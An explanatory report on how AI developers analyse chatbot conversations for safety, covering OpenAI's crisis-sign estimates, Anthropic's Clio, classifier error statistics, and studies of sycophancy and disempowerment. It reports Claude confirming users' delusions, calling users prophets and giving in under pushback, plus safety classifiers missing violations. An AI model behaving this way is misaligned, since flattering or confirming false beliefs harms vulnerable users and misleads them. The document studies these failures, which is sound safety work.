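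The findings on well-being changed between versions of the paper. In March 2025, the researchers reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, after controlling for how long each person had used ChatGPT. Heavy use of the neutral voice seemed to go with less socialising and more problematic use. OpenAI included a version of these results in its public summary. The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects from the version of ChatGPT or the type of conversation.

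The revised result should replace the earlier one. The March analysis could also be misleading because it adjusted for how long participants used ChatGPT, which they decided after they had started talking to their assigned version. If the engaging voice kept some people talking longer, for example, text and voice users with the same total time might be quite different kinds of people. Adjusting for time can therefore bring back the differences between groups that random assignment was meant to prevent.

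Finding no significant effect does not rule out a small one. With about 327 people using each version, a simple comparison of two versions would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller difference.

People who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. In the March results, total time spent had a correlation of −0.217 with the change in how much people socialised, so it accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that change. The cause is unclear. Heavy use might reduce the time people spend with friends, but people who are losing touch with friends might also turn to ChatGPT. Those who socialised less at the start did go on to use it slightly more, with a correlation of −0.09.

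In the same results, participants as a whole were less lonely by the end of the trial but also socialised less. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT contributed to either change.

The outcomes were also self-reported, and someone who has become dependent on a chatbot may not notice or want to admit it. Four weeks may be too short for serious effects to develop. About 61% of the 2,539 people OpenAI and MIT recruited did not complete the study, and they may have differed from those who did.

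### Estimating how many users show signs of crisis

Seven months after the study with MIT, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how common signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking and emotional reliance were. The company had written detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the signs of each problem and to good and bad ChatGPT responses.

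| Problem | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.15% of them would be 750,000 people. The three groups overlap, so adding their counts would overstate the total.

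These figures count signs in conversations and are not diagnoses. A classifier may miss someone in crisis who asks ChatGPT only for recipes, or mistake a dark joke for a sign of distress. OpenAI also warns that because these signs are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures substantially.

OpenAI made a series of changes to ChatGPT around the time of the report. On 2 September 2025, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company updated its default model, GPT-5, on 3 October. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

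OpenAI measured the improvement in three ways:

| Problem | Fall in inadequate responses in real use | Fall according to clinicians | Adequate responses in an automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

All three measures show improvement, but the sizes of the improvements are not comparable. The figures for real use and the automated test are relative to an earlier version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model. The automated test also uses deliberately difficult conversations, so a score of 92% does not mean that 8% of users with signs of psychosis receive an inadequate response.

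The figures for real use matter most for safety, but they do not include the rate of inadequate responses before or after the change. A 65% fall could be from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the first would leave far more people with inadequate responses. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI attributes the fall to the new model and other safeguards together, so the figure does not show how much the model contributed.

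More than 170 clinicians helped with the work. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated over 1,800 responses, and pairs of ratings agreed 71% to 77% of the time, compared with about 50% if each rater had called half of the responses bad at random. The ratings are therefore informative, but experts often disagree about what ChatGPT should say to someone in crisis. Clinicians from the same group also wrote ideal responses and advised OpenAI on its approach, so the review was not fully independent.

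The October report does not say who or what read the real conversations behind its estimates. The March study stated that only automated classifiers had read the conversations it analyzed. OpenAI should have been just as clear in October, because suicidal thoughts are such a private subject.

OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. Those tests already covered suicide and self-harm.

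Some problems become clear only when several messages are read together. In 2026, OpenAI described safety summaries, which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise signs of danger scattered through otherwise ordinary conversations. The work covers self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI says it may later try similar methods for biological and cyber risks. In its internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday responses with and without the summaries.

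## How accurate are the patterns and the counts?

Clio sorts conversations by topic well, at least in Anthropic's own tests. There is much less evidence on whether a language model can reliably judge how a chatbot behaved or how a user felt, which safety teams often need to know. Rare harms are especially hard to count, because even a good classifier can be wrong about most of the conversations it flags.

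### How Anthropic tested Clio

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on synthetic conversations whose mix of topics they knew, because the true mix in a million private conversations is unknown. They chose 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude invent narrower topics within each one and write 19,476 conversations about them, spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without access to the categories, then assigned each cluster to the best-fitting of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

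Accuracy varied little by language, from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. It fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the test itself, because Claude wrote the harmful conversations evasively and some of the 18 categories overlapped. Still, a safety team should probably expect accuracy closer to 84%.

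Anthropic also checked individual steps by hand, using real conversations.

| Question | Amount reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the summary reflect the conversation? | 200 conversations | Yes for 96% |
| Does the title fit the cluster? | 183 clusters | Yes for 99% of clusters of ordinary conversations and 96% of clusters of potentially harmful ones |
| Does the conversation belong in its cluster? | 5,904 conversations | About 3% did not clearly belong |
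| Do Claude's ratings of harmfulness match people's? | 200 conversations | Rank correlation of 0.84 |

Many of the misplaced conversations were near misses, such as a request to analyse a stock that was put in a cluster about business case studies. Summaries mostly went wrong in long conversations on several topics, where Claude left out some of the user's requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones.

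These are good results on a fairly easy test. Claude both wrote and sorted the synthetic conversations, so they may have been tidier than what people really type. Choosing between 20 broad categories is also much easier than separating Priya's lease dispute from a student's quarrel over a deposit. The manual review is more reassuring because it used real conversations and narrower clusters, although Anthropic was checking its own work.

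### Judging behaviour is harder than naming a topic

In August 2026, Anthropic warned that the 2024 accuracy figures cover only topics. The original tests did not ask Claude to judge a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state, and Anthropic says nobody should cite the figures in support of such results. The 94% figure therefore supports a finding that many people ask about commercial leases, but not a finding that Claude often invents clauses. The 0.84 correlation for harmfulness, which goes a little beyond topics, shows that Claude and the reviewers ranked conversations in a similar order, but they could still disagree about how many were harmful.

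Researchers have to check the answers to each new kind of question separately, which is difficult without reading the conversations. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Clio to study how people work with Claude in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, and tested their questions on public WildChat conversations first. They labelled ten conversations by hand for each question. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers initially matched their labels 56% of the time, and they reworded the instructions until the answers matched every time.

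Ten conversations is a very small test, because a classifier that is right only 74% of the time would get all ten right in about one attempt in 20. The researchers had also adjusted their wording to fit those same ten. A further trial on 10,000 WildChat conversations led them to change some five-point scales to six points, to discourage the model from defaulting to the middle.

A question that works on WildChat can also fail on real traffic. Anthropic (2026) reports that this happened in its pilot with outside researchers, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld all the results of one question because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading clusters, but nobody could confirm this by opening a few of the conversations.

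Conversations that users choose to share offer a partial solution. In a usage study that covered advice and coaching, Anthropic compared Claude's labels with those of human raters on conversations that users had submitted, for example with feedback or a bug report. The raters also judged Claude's behaviour by checking whether it had pushed back. But people who report bugs may use Claude differently from everyone else, so a question that works on their conversations might not work on others.

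### How to read a cluster

Anthropic's guidance describes several ways clusters can mislead. One is that Claude gives a forced answer when a question doesn't allow "nothing notable". In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and might decide that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running, since reading is a sedentary hobby. Staff can avoid this by allowing an empty answer, or by running a classifier first and clustering only the conversations it flags.

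Descriptions also tend to overstate problems. Anthropic tells the model that writes them to slightly prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude is already inclined to name a problem, however minor. Legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats may become "overconfidence". Priya's conversation could easily be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", along with the conversations of many tenants who had received sensible help. This tendency is useful when staff are looking for new problems, since missing a real problem is usually worse than checking a false alarm, but it makes the descriptions a poor guide to how serious or common a problem is.

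Cluster sizes change between runs, and they can also misstate how common a behaviour or topic is. If Claude describes one behaviour in several ways, Clio may split it across several clusters. Clio also puts each conversation in a single cluster, even when the conversation covers several topics. If people often mention loneliness near the end of conversations about work, Clio might put most of those conversations in a cluster about work, making loneliness look rarer than it is.

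This is why Anthropic advises counting with fixed categories instead. To find out how often Claude invents legal clauses, staff could have a model answer a yes-or-no question about every conversation about law, then count the yeses. They could then cluster the conversations marked yes to see whether the problem mostly affects leases, employment contracts or something else. The category has the same definition in every run, but the accuracy of the count depends on how well the model applies it.

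### How well language models label conversations

Researchers usually test a model's labels by comparing them with people's. The share on which they agree can be misleading when a label is rare. If a harm occurs in 0.1% of conversations, a classifier that always answers no is right 99.9% of the time. Many studies therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

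Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), raters agreed 98.2% of the time on whether a user had praised a chatbot, but kappa was only 0.13 because praise was so rare that a few disagreements were enough to lower it. For rare labels, it is more useful to know how many real cases a model misses and how many cases it flags wrongly.

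Models can label conversations very accurately when the task is narrow and the instructions are clear. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) examined customer service chats at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Two trained human assistants labelled 500 chats without seeing the model's answers. On empathy, scored from 1 to 3, the people and the model agreed 95% of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88. Kappa was above 0.8 for all the other measures.

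The results are weaker for conversations closer to a safety team's concerns. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), agreement (kappa) between the model and the majority of three human raters was 0.566. Agreement among the human raters was only slightly higher, at 0.613. The researchers also read every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent ones. This check removed the false alarms but could not find messages the model had missed.

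A model cannot be reliably right about a question that has no agreed answer. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two researchers each judged whether the chatbot had completed the user's task in 300 WildChat conversations. They agreed with each other on 62% of labels, and with the model on 52% and 39%. Their sample deliberately included many examples of the rarer labels, and they estimate that they would agree with the model on 72% and 81% of the whole dataset. Many of their disagreements were over conversations with no real task, such as one in which the user typed only "Hi".

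Random mistakes tend to average out in a large sample, but a consistent bias does not. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to label conversations with AI companions. The model often mislabelled a chatbot's agreement with a user's beliefs as validation, so the published rate of agreement is a lower bound. A developer that tracked sycophancy this way could easily underestimate it.

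In the same study, switching to a different labelling model changed the labels three to five times more than quadrupling the context the model received. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that models err in different directions, so replacing one partway through a project can reverse the project's conclusion. AI developers replace their models often, so they should run the old and new labelling models on the same conversations before treating a rise or fall in a harm as real.

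The broadest test is *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies with 18 models and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Labels from the best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and labels from small models for about half. The errors were more often missed effects than false ones. Newer models may do better, but even highly accurate models in the study sometimes led to false conclusions. Clio uses a small, cheap model to read each conversation, which is a weakness given these error rates.

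Baumann and colleagues found that human labels gave the best protection against false discoveries. An analysis based on only 100 human labels had a false-positive rate of around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. But collecting human labels requires people to read conversations, which a privacy-preserving system is meant to avoid.

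### Why most flags for a rare harm can be wrong

Suppose a harm occurs in 0.1% of conversations. A classifier catches 95% of the real cases, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, which is its false-positive rate. In 100,000 conversations, the results would look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
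| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags are correct, or about 9%. The classifier rarely flags a harmless conversation, but there are 999 harmless conversations for every harmful one. A developer that published the raw count would report a rate of 1.1%, eleven times the true one. Trends would also be hard to see, because if the number of harmful conversations doubled, the number of flags would rise by only about 9%.

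OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That rate is so low that a classifier could produce it even if there were no real cases, by wrongly flagging 0.07% of users. The estimate may still be accurate, but readers need the classifier's error rates to know how much to trust it.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to correct raw counts for the model's known errors. The usual correction is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also sets out. With *m* for the measured rate, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate:

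true rate = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, this is (1.094% − 1%) / (95% − 1%), which gives the correct answer of 0.1%. But the formula works only if the developer knows the false-positive rate very precisely. If the rate were really 0.9% and the developer assumed 1%, the estimated rate of harm would be slightly below zero. To estimate the false-positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to check about 150,000 harmless conversations.

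Pinterest has faced the same problem when measuring how many views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, calculate that at a true rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. Pinterest therefore writes its instructions to keep false positives low, and compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three people before using them. When the measured rate jumps, specialists review the items that contributed most before anyone accepts the rise as real. As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches a tenth of the measured rate. In the example above, it is more than nine tenths.

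An easier check is to have authorised staff read a random sample of the flagged conversations. If they read 1,000 and found that about 9% had been flagged correctly, the developer could lower its estimate from 1.1% to about 0.1%, which would leave out only the cases the classifier had missed. This exposes far fewer private conversations than reading a sample of all traffic, but the people who wrote them may still object. A more capable model could check the sample instead, although it may repeat some of the classifier's mistakes.

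### How many conversations it takes to find a rare failure

A sample also has to be large enough to contain the failure. For a 95% chance of including at least one case of a failure with rate *p*, a developer needs about 3/*p* conversations. The chance of missing every case in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For a rate of 0.001%, the developer needs about 300,000 conversations.

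That is affordable, but finding the case would still be hard. A sample of 300,000 would contain about three real cases on average, and a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would also raise some 3,000 false alarms. Clustering needs a still larger sample. With a minimum cluster size of 50, the developer would need about 6.2 million conversations for a 95% chance of having enough cases, even if Clio put every case in the same cluster. The largest run that Tamkin and colleagues describe covered 2.3 million.

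### What conversations cannot show

Even a perfect labeller could not always tell what a user intended. A worried carer, a crime writer and a poisoner could all use the same words to ask how much of a sedative is dangerous for an elderly person. Tamkin and colleagues add that people can split a harmful project into several requests to different AI models, so that no single developer has all of them.

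Conversations also show little about what happens afterwards. Priya's transcript ends with a draft letter, so it does not show whether she sent it, or whether she lost the shop because she relied on bad advice. OpenAI and MIT used questionnaires in their trial for the same reason.

A search that finds nothing cannot prove that a harm is absent. If a perfect classifier found no cases in 300,000 random conversations, the developer could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.001%. If the classifier caught only one case in five, that limit would rise to 0.005%. If nobody had measured what share of cases it catches, the developer could not calculate a limit. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that monitor automated transactions, makes this argument about a judge that reported no defects. Without independent human labels, that result gave no information about the true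 rate. Deliberate misuse is even harder to rule out, because the people responsible can change their wording until the classifier misses it.

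## What safety problems has usage analysis found, and what was done about them?

Usage analysis has found networks of spammers, blind spots in safety classifiers, and a tendency for Claude to side with users when they talk about their partners and relatives. Anthropic acted on several of these findings, but it has published a comparison of models before and after an attempted fix for only one problem found with Clio, sycophancy in relationship advice.

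### Spam, explicit role-play and resold access

Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases in which Clio's findings led Anthropic to remove accounts. In one of them, in late September 2024, Clio revealed a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Many honest businesses ask for keywords, and no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier that reads one conversation at a time would have missed the abuse. The only sign of it was the repetition across accounts. Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were automated and coordinated, and removed them.

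In another cluster, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Each conversation broke the rules, so an ordinary classifier could have flagged it, but Anthropic doesn't usually ban people for a single violation of this kind. It removed these accounts because Clio provided evidence that they were working together.

The third case involved people reselling access to Claude. Heavy traffic from several accounts had looked suspicious. Clio may have mattered less here, since counting messages per account might have raised the same suspicion.

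Clio groups conversations by meaning, so spammers can't escape it just by changing a few words. Searching for repeated phrases takes less computation, but Tamkin and colleagues say several groups of coordinated accounts used formats that would have evaded such a search.

In each case, Clio only pointed to suspicious conversations. Authorised staff then read them and decided what to do. Anthropic did not ban anyone automatically on the basis of a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues do not say how many accounts Anthropic removed, how long those accounts had been active, or whether the same people came back with new ones. The bans dealt with the immediate problem, but there is no published evidence of how long the effect lasted.

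### Watching a product launch and an election

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer by itself. The company had tested it for dangerous uses but expected that its tests had missed some. Claude picked out conversations in which it had operated a computer, and staff ran Clio on them. Tamkin and colleagues say the results helped Anthropic refine its safety measures and act against some accounts. They don't name any harm that Clio discovered or any safety measure that changed, so it is hard to tell whether Clio found anything the earlier tests had missed.

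Tamkin and colleagues give more detail about the months before the US elections. Most clusters were harmless, such as one about how the American political system works. Anthropic followed up on others with further Clio runs and some manual review, and in some cases removed accounts. Most of the activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already banned. Staff were looking for unknown risks but mostly found a known one, which a classifier for campaign material could probably have found too. It is still mildly reassuring that Tamkin and colleagues reported no new kind of election abuse after such a broad search.

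### Where the safety classifiers went wrong

Anthropic also used Clio to check its existing safety classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read a random sample of conversations and gave each a concern score from 1 (least worrying) to 5 (most worrying). For each cluster, staff compared the average score with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Squaring 0.71 gives about 0.5, so each measure accounted for about half of the variation in the other. Agreement on individual conversations may well have been weaker, because averaging over a cluster hides many disagreements.

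The clusters where the two measures disagreed were the useful ones. A low concern score with many flags suggested false alarms, and a high concern score with few flags suggested that the classifiers were missing conversations they should have flagged.

| Conversations | Likely error | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés and job applications | False alarm | Personal details may have resembled an attempt to track someone |
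| Profile pictures and headshots | False alarm | Users only wanted help choosing a picture |
| Programming questions about security, networks or web scraping | False alarm | Classifiers sometimes mistook them for hacking |
| Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics | False alarm | The text is full of weapons, attacks and damage |
| Translations of sexually explicit text | Missed violation | Classifiers often failed to flag them |
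| Requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence | Missed violation | Classifiers flagged 60% |
| Unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes | Missed violation | Classifiers flagged 31% |

User complaints would probably not have revealed the missed violations, since someone who gets the explicit translation he asked for has no reason to complain. Testers could have checked translations before release, but only if they had thought to do so. Staff could also have found these errors by reading a random sample of conversations, but that would have intruded much more on users' privacy.

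The comparison has a weakness, because Tamkin and colleagues judged the classifiers against a concern score that also came from a language model, and treated that score as correct. A résumé is clearly harmless, but for role-play on sensitive themes the classifiers may sometimes have been right and Claude wrong. The comparison also can't reveal harm that both overlooked. A missed flag doesn't mean that Claude did what the user wanted, because it may have refused.

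Tamkin and colleagues present these findings as a way to improve the classifiers, but they do not report flag rates for a revised classifier. Anthropic could have measured the effect fairly easily by running one on the same clusters. A good revision would catch more of the translations without flagging more résumés.

### How Claude responds to people who want support

Anthropic's later studies looked at harm that Claude itself might cause. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used Clio to study conversations in which people wanted something personal from Claude, such as relationship advice, coaching, counselling, company or romantic role-play. After excluding requests to write stories and other content, it found 131,484 such conversations, or 2.9% of about 4.5 million. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic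 or sexual role-play less than 0.1%.

Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, either by refusing a request or by challenging something the user had said, including harsh remarks about themselves. It usually did so for safety reasons, such as to avoid giving dangerous weight-loss advice. The figure is hard to interpret because the study did not assess how often Claude should have pushed back. A rate of 10% might be plenty if most people wanted sensible help with a job search, but it would be far too low if many were describing one side of a bitter argument.

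The study also measured whether people's language became more positive during a conversation. A model rated messages from very negative to very positive, and Anthropic compared the first three messages in each conversation with the last three. Conversations ended slightly more positively than they began. This is weak evidence that Claude helped, because people tend to start by describing a problem and then move on to more neutral details, and because someone whose delusion Claude has just confirmed might also sound happier.

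Anthropic did not study delusions in this work, and it did not follow people from one conversation to the next, so it could not look for growing dependence. It said it was already using the findings in its consultations and joint testing with ThroughLine, an online crisis support company. It did not report changing Claude or repeating the measurement.

### Conversations that may weaken people's judgement

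About seven months later, Anthropic published a study of disempowerment, which the companionship research had left out. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to look for it in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The paper defines disempowerment as a person coming to hold false beliefs about reality, making value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values.

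A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to cause these problems. Suppose a man called Tom asks Claude why his sister didn't invite him to dinner. Claude could go wrong in three ways:

| Kind of distortion | What Claude might do | Severe cases in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Confirm that his sister is plotting against him | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
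| Value judgement | Declare that she is toxic and that he owes her nothing | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | Write all his messages to her, which he sends unchanged | 1 in 6,000 |

Tom's conversation might not count as severe. The researchers used four levels, from none to severe, and reserved "severe" for cases such as confirming a delusion or making decisions for someone in many parts of life. Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations.

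The risk was concentrated in conversations about personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% for software development. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis, and distortion was more common in those conversations.

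Clustering revealed common patterns in the worst cases. In some, people cited ordinary technical glitches and coincidences as proof that someone was following them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In others, Claude agreed that the user was a prophet or a god. The user would suggest a false belief, Claude would agree, and the user would build on the answer. Claude seldom invented the belief itself.

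The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, someone appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some of these people had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, people appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude drafted, which they later regretted. Some wrote, "It wasn't me." Both figures probably understate the problem, because people who regret a message may never return to tell Claude.

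### Why ratings would not have revealed the problem

Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifiers on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average when people appeared to have acted against their values or adopted someone else's moral judgement, but above average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. A developer that relied on ratings would therefore have judged some of the most dangerous answers to be good ones.

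After press reports had shown that chatbots could encourage delusions, usage analysis estimated how common the problem was and described the situations in which it arose.

The estimate is rough. Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the levels, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation as mild would fail only on the severe cases. The first filter, a smaller model, also discarded about 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of a problem.

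The clusters showed one of the classifiers' mistakes, which would not have been visible from the count alone. The researchers had asked for conversations in which people treated Claude as an authority, for example by calling it "Master", but the results also included people who wanted Claude to call *them* master.

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but the increase continued over several months, and the people who left ratings may have changed too. For example, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people would have complained about them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the rated conversations. The analysis relied on Opus 4.5, released in November, so it could not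 have detected the rise until about five months after it began.

Sharma and colleagues then tested one possible cause, the preference models that developers often use to train chatbots. These models predict how good people would find a response. The researchers wrote 360 prompts likely to produce disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a standard preference model to pick the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger groups. The share of disempowering answers picked would have risen with group size if the model tended to score them higher than other answers, and fallen if it tended to score them lower. The share barely changed, so this part of training probably neither caused the problem nor fixed it.

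In their paper, Sharma and colleagues suggest several remedies as future work, including training on long-term outcomes and having Claude occasionally check in with users. Anthropic adds in its summary of the study that its safeguards mostly look at one exchange at a time and can miss a pattern that builds up slowly. Neither the paper nor the summary reports a change to Claude. Anthropic later said it had begun to monitor honesty and respect for users' autonomy in the safety reports it publishes with new models, but did not say this study was the reason.

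### Real conversations as tests for new models

By the time of the disempowerment study, Anthropic was already using real conversations to test new models. It took conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, gave a new model the opening part of each as if the model had written the earlier replies, and graded its next response. Anthropic calls this stress-testing. The test is hard because models tend to stay consistent with earlier replies that appear to be their own.

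Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time on real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1. Users had chosen to share these conversations, and older models had handled some of them badly. Anthropic doesn't attribute the improvement to a finding from Clio.

The results for sycophancy were much worse. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not selected conversations in which the earlier model had behaved badly, so some may have needed little correction. Still, in simulated conversations, Opus 4.5's sycophancy score was at least 70% lower than that of Opus 4.1, so a developer that used only the simulations might have thought the problem was nearly solved. Anthropic thinks Opus 4.5 rarely corrected course partly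 because the company had deliberately made it less inclined to push back than Haiku 4.5, whose pushback users sometimes found excessive.

### The study that changed a model

The best-documented case of Clio influencing a model's training comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, published on 30 April 2026. Anthropic took a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and kept those from unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job, and excluded requests for general information.

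Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, gave only deserved praise and spoke frankly. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because they were a much more common subject. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the total, and so about a third of the sycophantic ones.

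Other methods had already found sycophancy, but usage analysis showed where it was most common. A general test with a failure rate of 9% could easily miss a 25% rate in one subject, especially if few of its prompts involved couples arguing.

Anthropic then looked into why Claude was more sycophantic in conversations about relationships. People pushed back against Claude in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback, compared with 9% of those without. But pushback can't be the whole explanation, because if the 18% and 9% rates applied to every subject, the extra pushback would raise the sycophancy rate by only about half a percentage point. Hearing only one side of a story probably matters too, as Anthropic suggests.

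Anthropic then turned the finding into training data:

1. It identified the ways people pushed back before Claude gave in, such as criticising its first assessment or adding a flood of one-sided detail.
2. It used these patterns to create invented conversations about relationships.
3. Claude wrote two responses to each one.
4. Another copy of Claude graded how well each response followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude's behaviour.

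Anthropic used this material to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It then tested both models on real conversations, shared through the feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. In relationship conversations, Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Sycophancy also fell across the other subjects, even though the new training material was only about relationships.

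The halving applies to the stress test, so it does not mean that the rate in ordinary relationship conversations fell from 25% to 12.5%. Anthropic also changed many other things between the two models, and it says that it cannot make a causal claim. Isolating the effect of the new material would have required training a version of Opus 4.7 without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, and people checked a small number of results.

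Some evidence also suggests that the fix was incomplete. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a press account of the company's own tests, reports that Opus 4.7's general sycophancy scores were very similar to those of earlier models. Expert testers still found it prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback", which is close to the weakness the new training was meant to address. A model can improve on relationship advice without improving much on a broader test, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

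The published dates do not show how long the fix took. The conversations came from March and April, but the press was already reporting on the finished Opus 4.7 in April. Anthropic probably spotted the pattern in earlier data, but it does not say when.

Anthropic also has not published the sycophancy rate in ordinary conversations with Opus 4.7, which would be the most direct test of the fix. OpenAI reported a change in real use after its October 2025 update for sensitive conversations. Anthropic could get a comparable figure by running the same classifier on a new sample of conversations about relationships.

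## Can private facts leak from the summaries?

Private facts can leak from summaries like Clio's if someone tries to extract them. Researchers have extracted facts about invented patients from a copy of the system. The tests published so far have not exposed a real Claude user. Anthropic's privacy test found no private information in Clio's final descriptions, but the test did not include an attack on the system.

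### Anthropic's privacy test

In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues measured how much private information survived each stage of Clio. They took 5,000 real conversations and had a model grade the text at three points. The model used the 1 to 5 scale, where a 1 or 2 means the text could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation.

| Text graded | Share with a grade of 1 or 2 |
|---|---|
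| Original conversations | About 10% |
| Short answers about each conversation | About 1.5% |
| Cluster descriptions | None (almost all scored 5, a few scored 4) |

The short answers cut the share of private text by about 85%. Grouping the answers and describing each group removed the rest.

These grades are useful only if the grading model can recognise private information. Tamkin and colleagues tested this on 1,237 examples. About half were harmless descriptions from a real run, and the others were similar descriptions to which people and models had added invented private details, such as names and addresses. The model classified 98% of the examples correctly.

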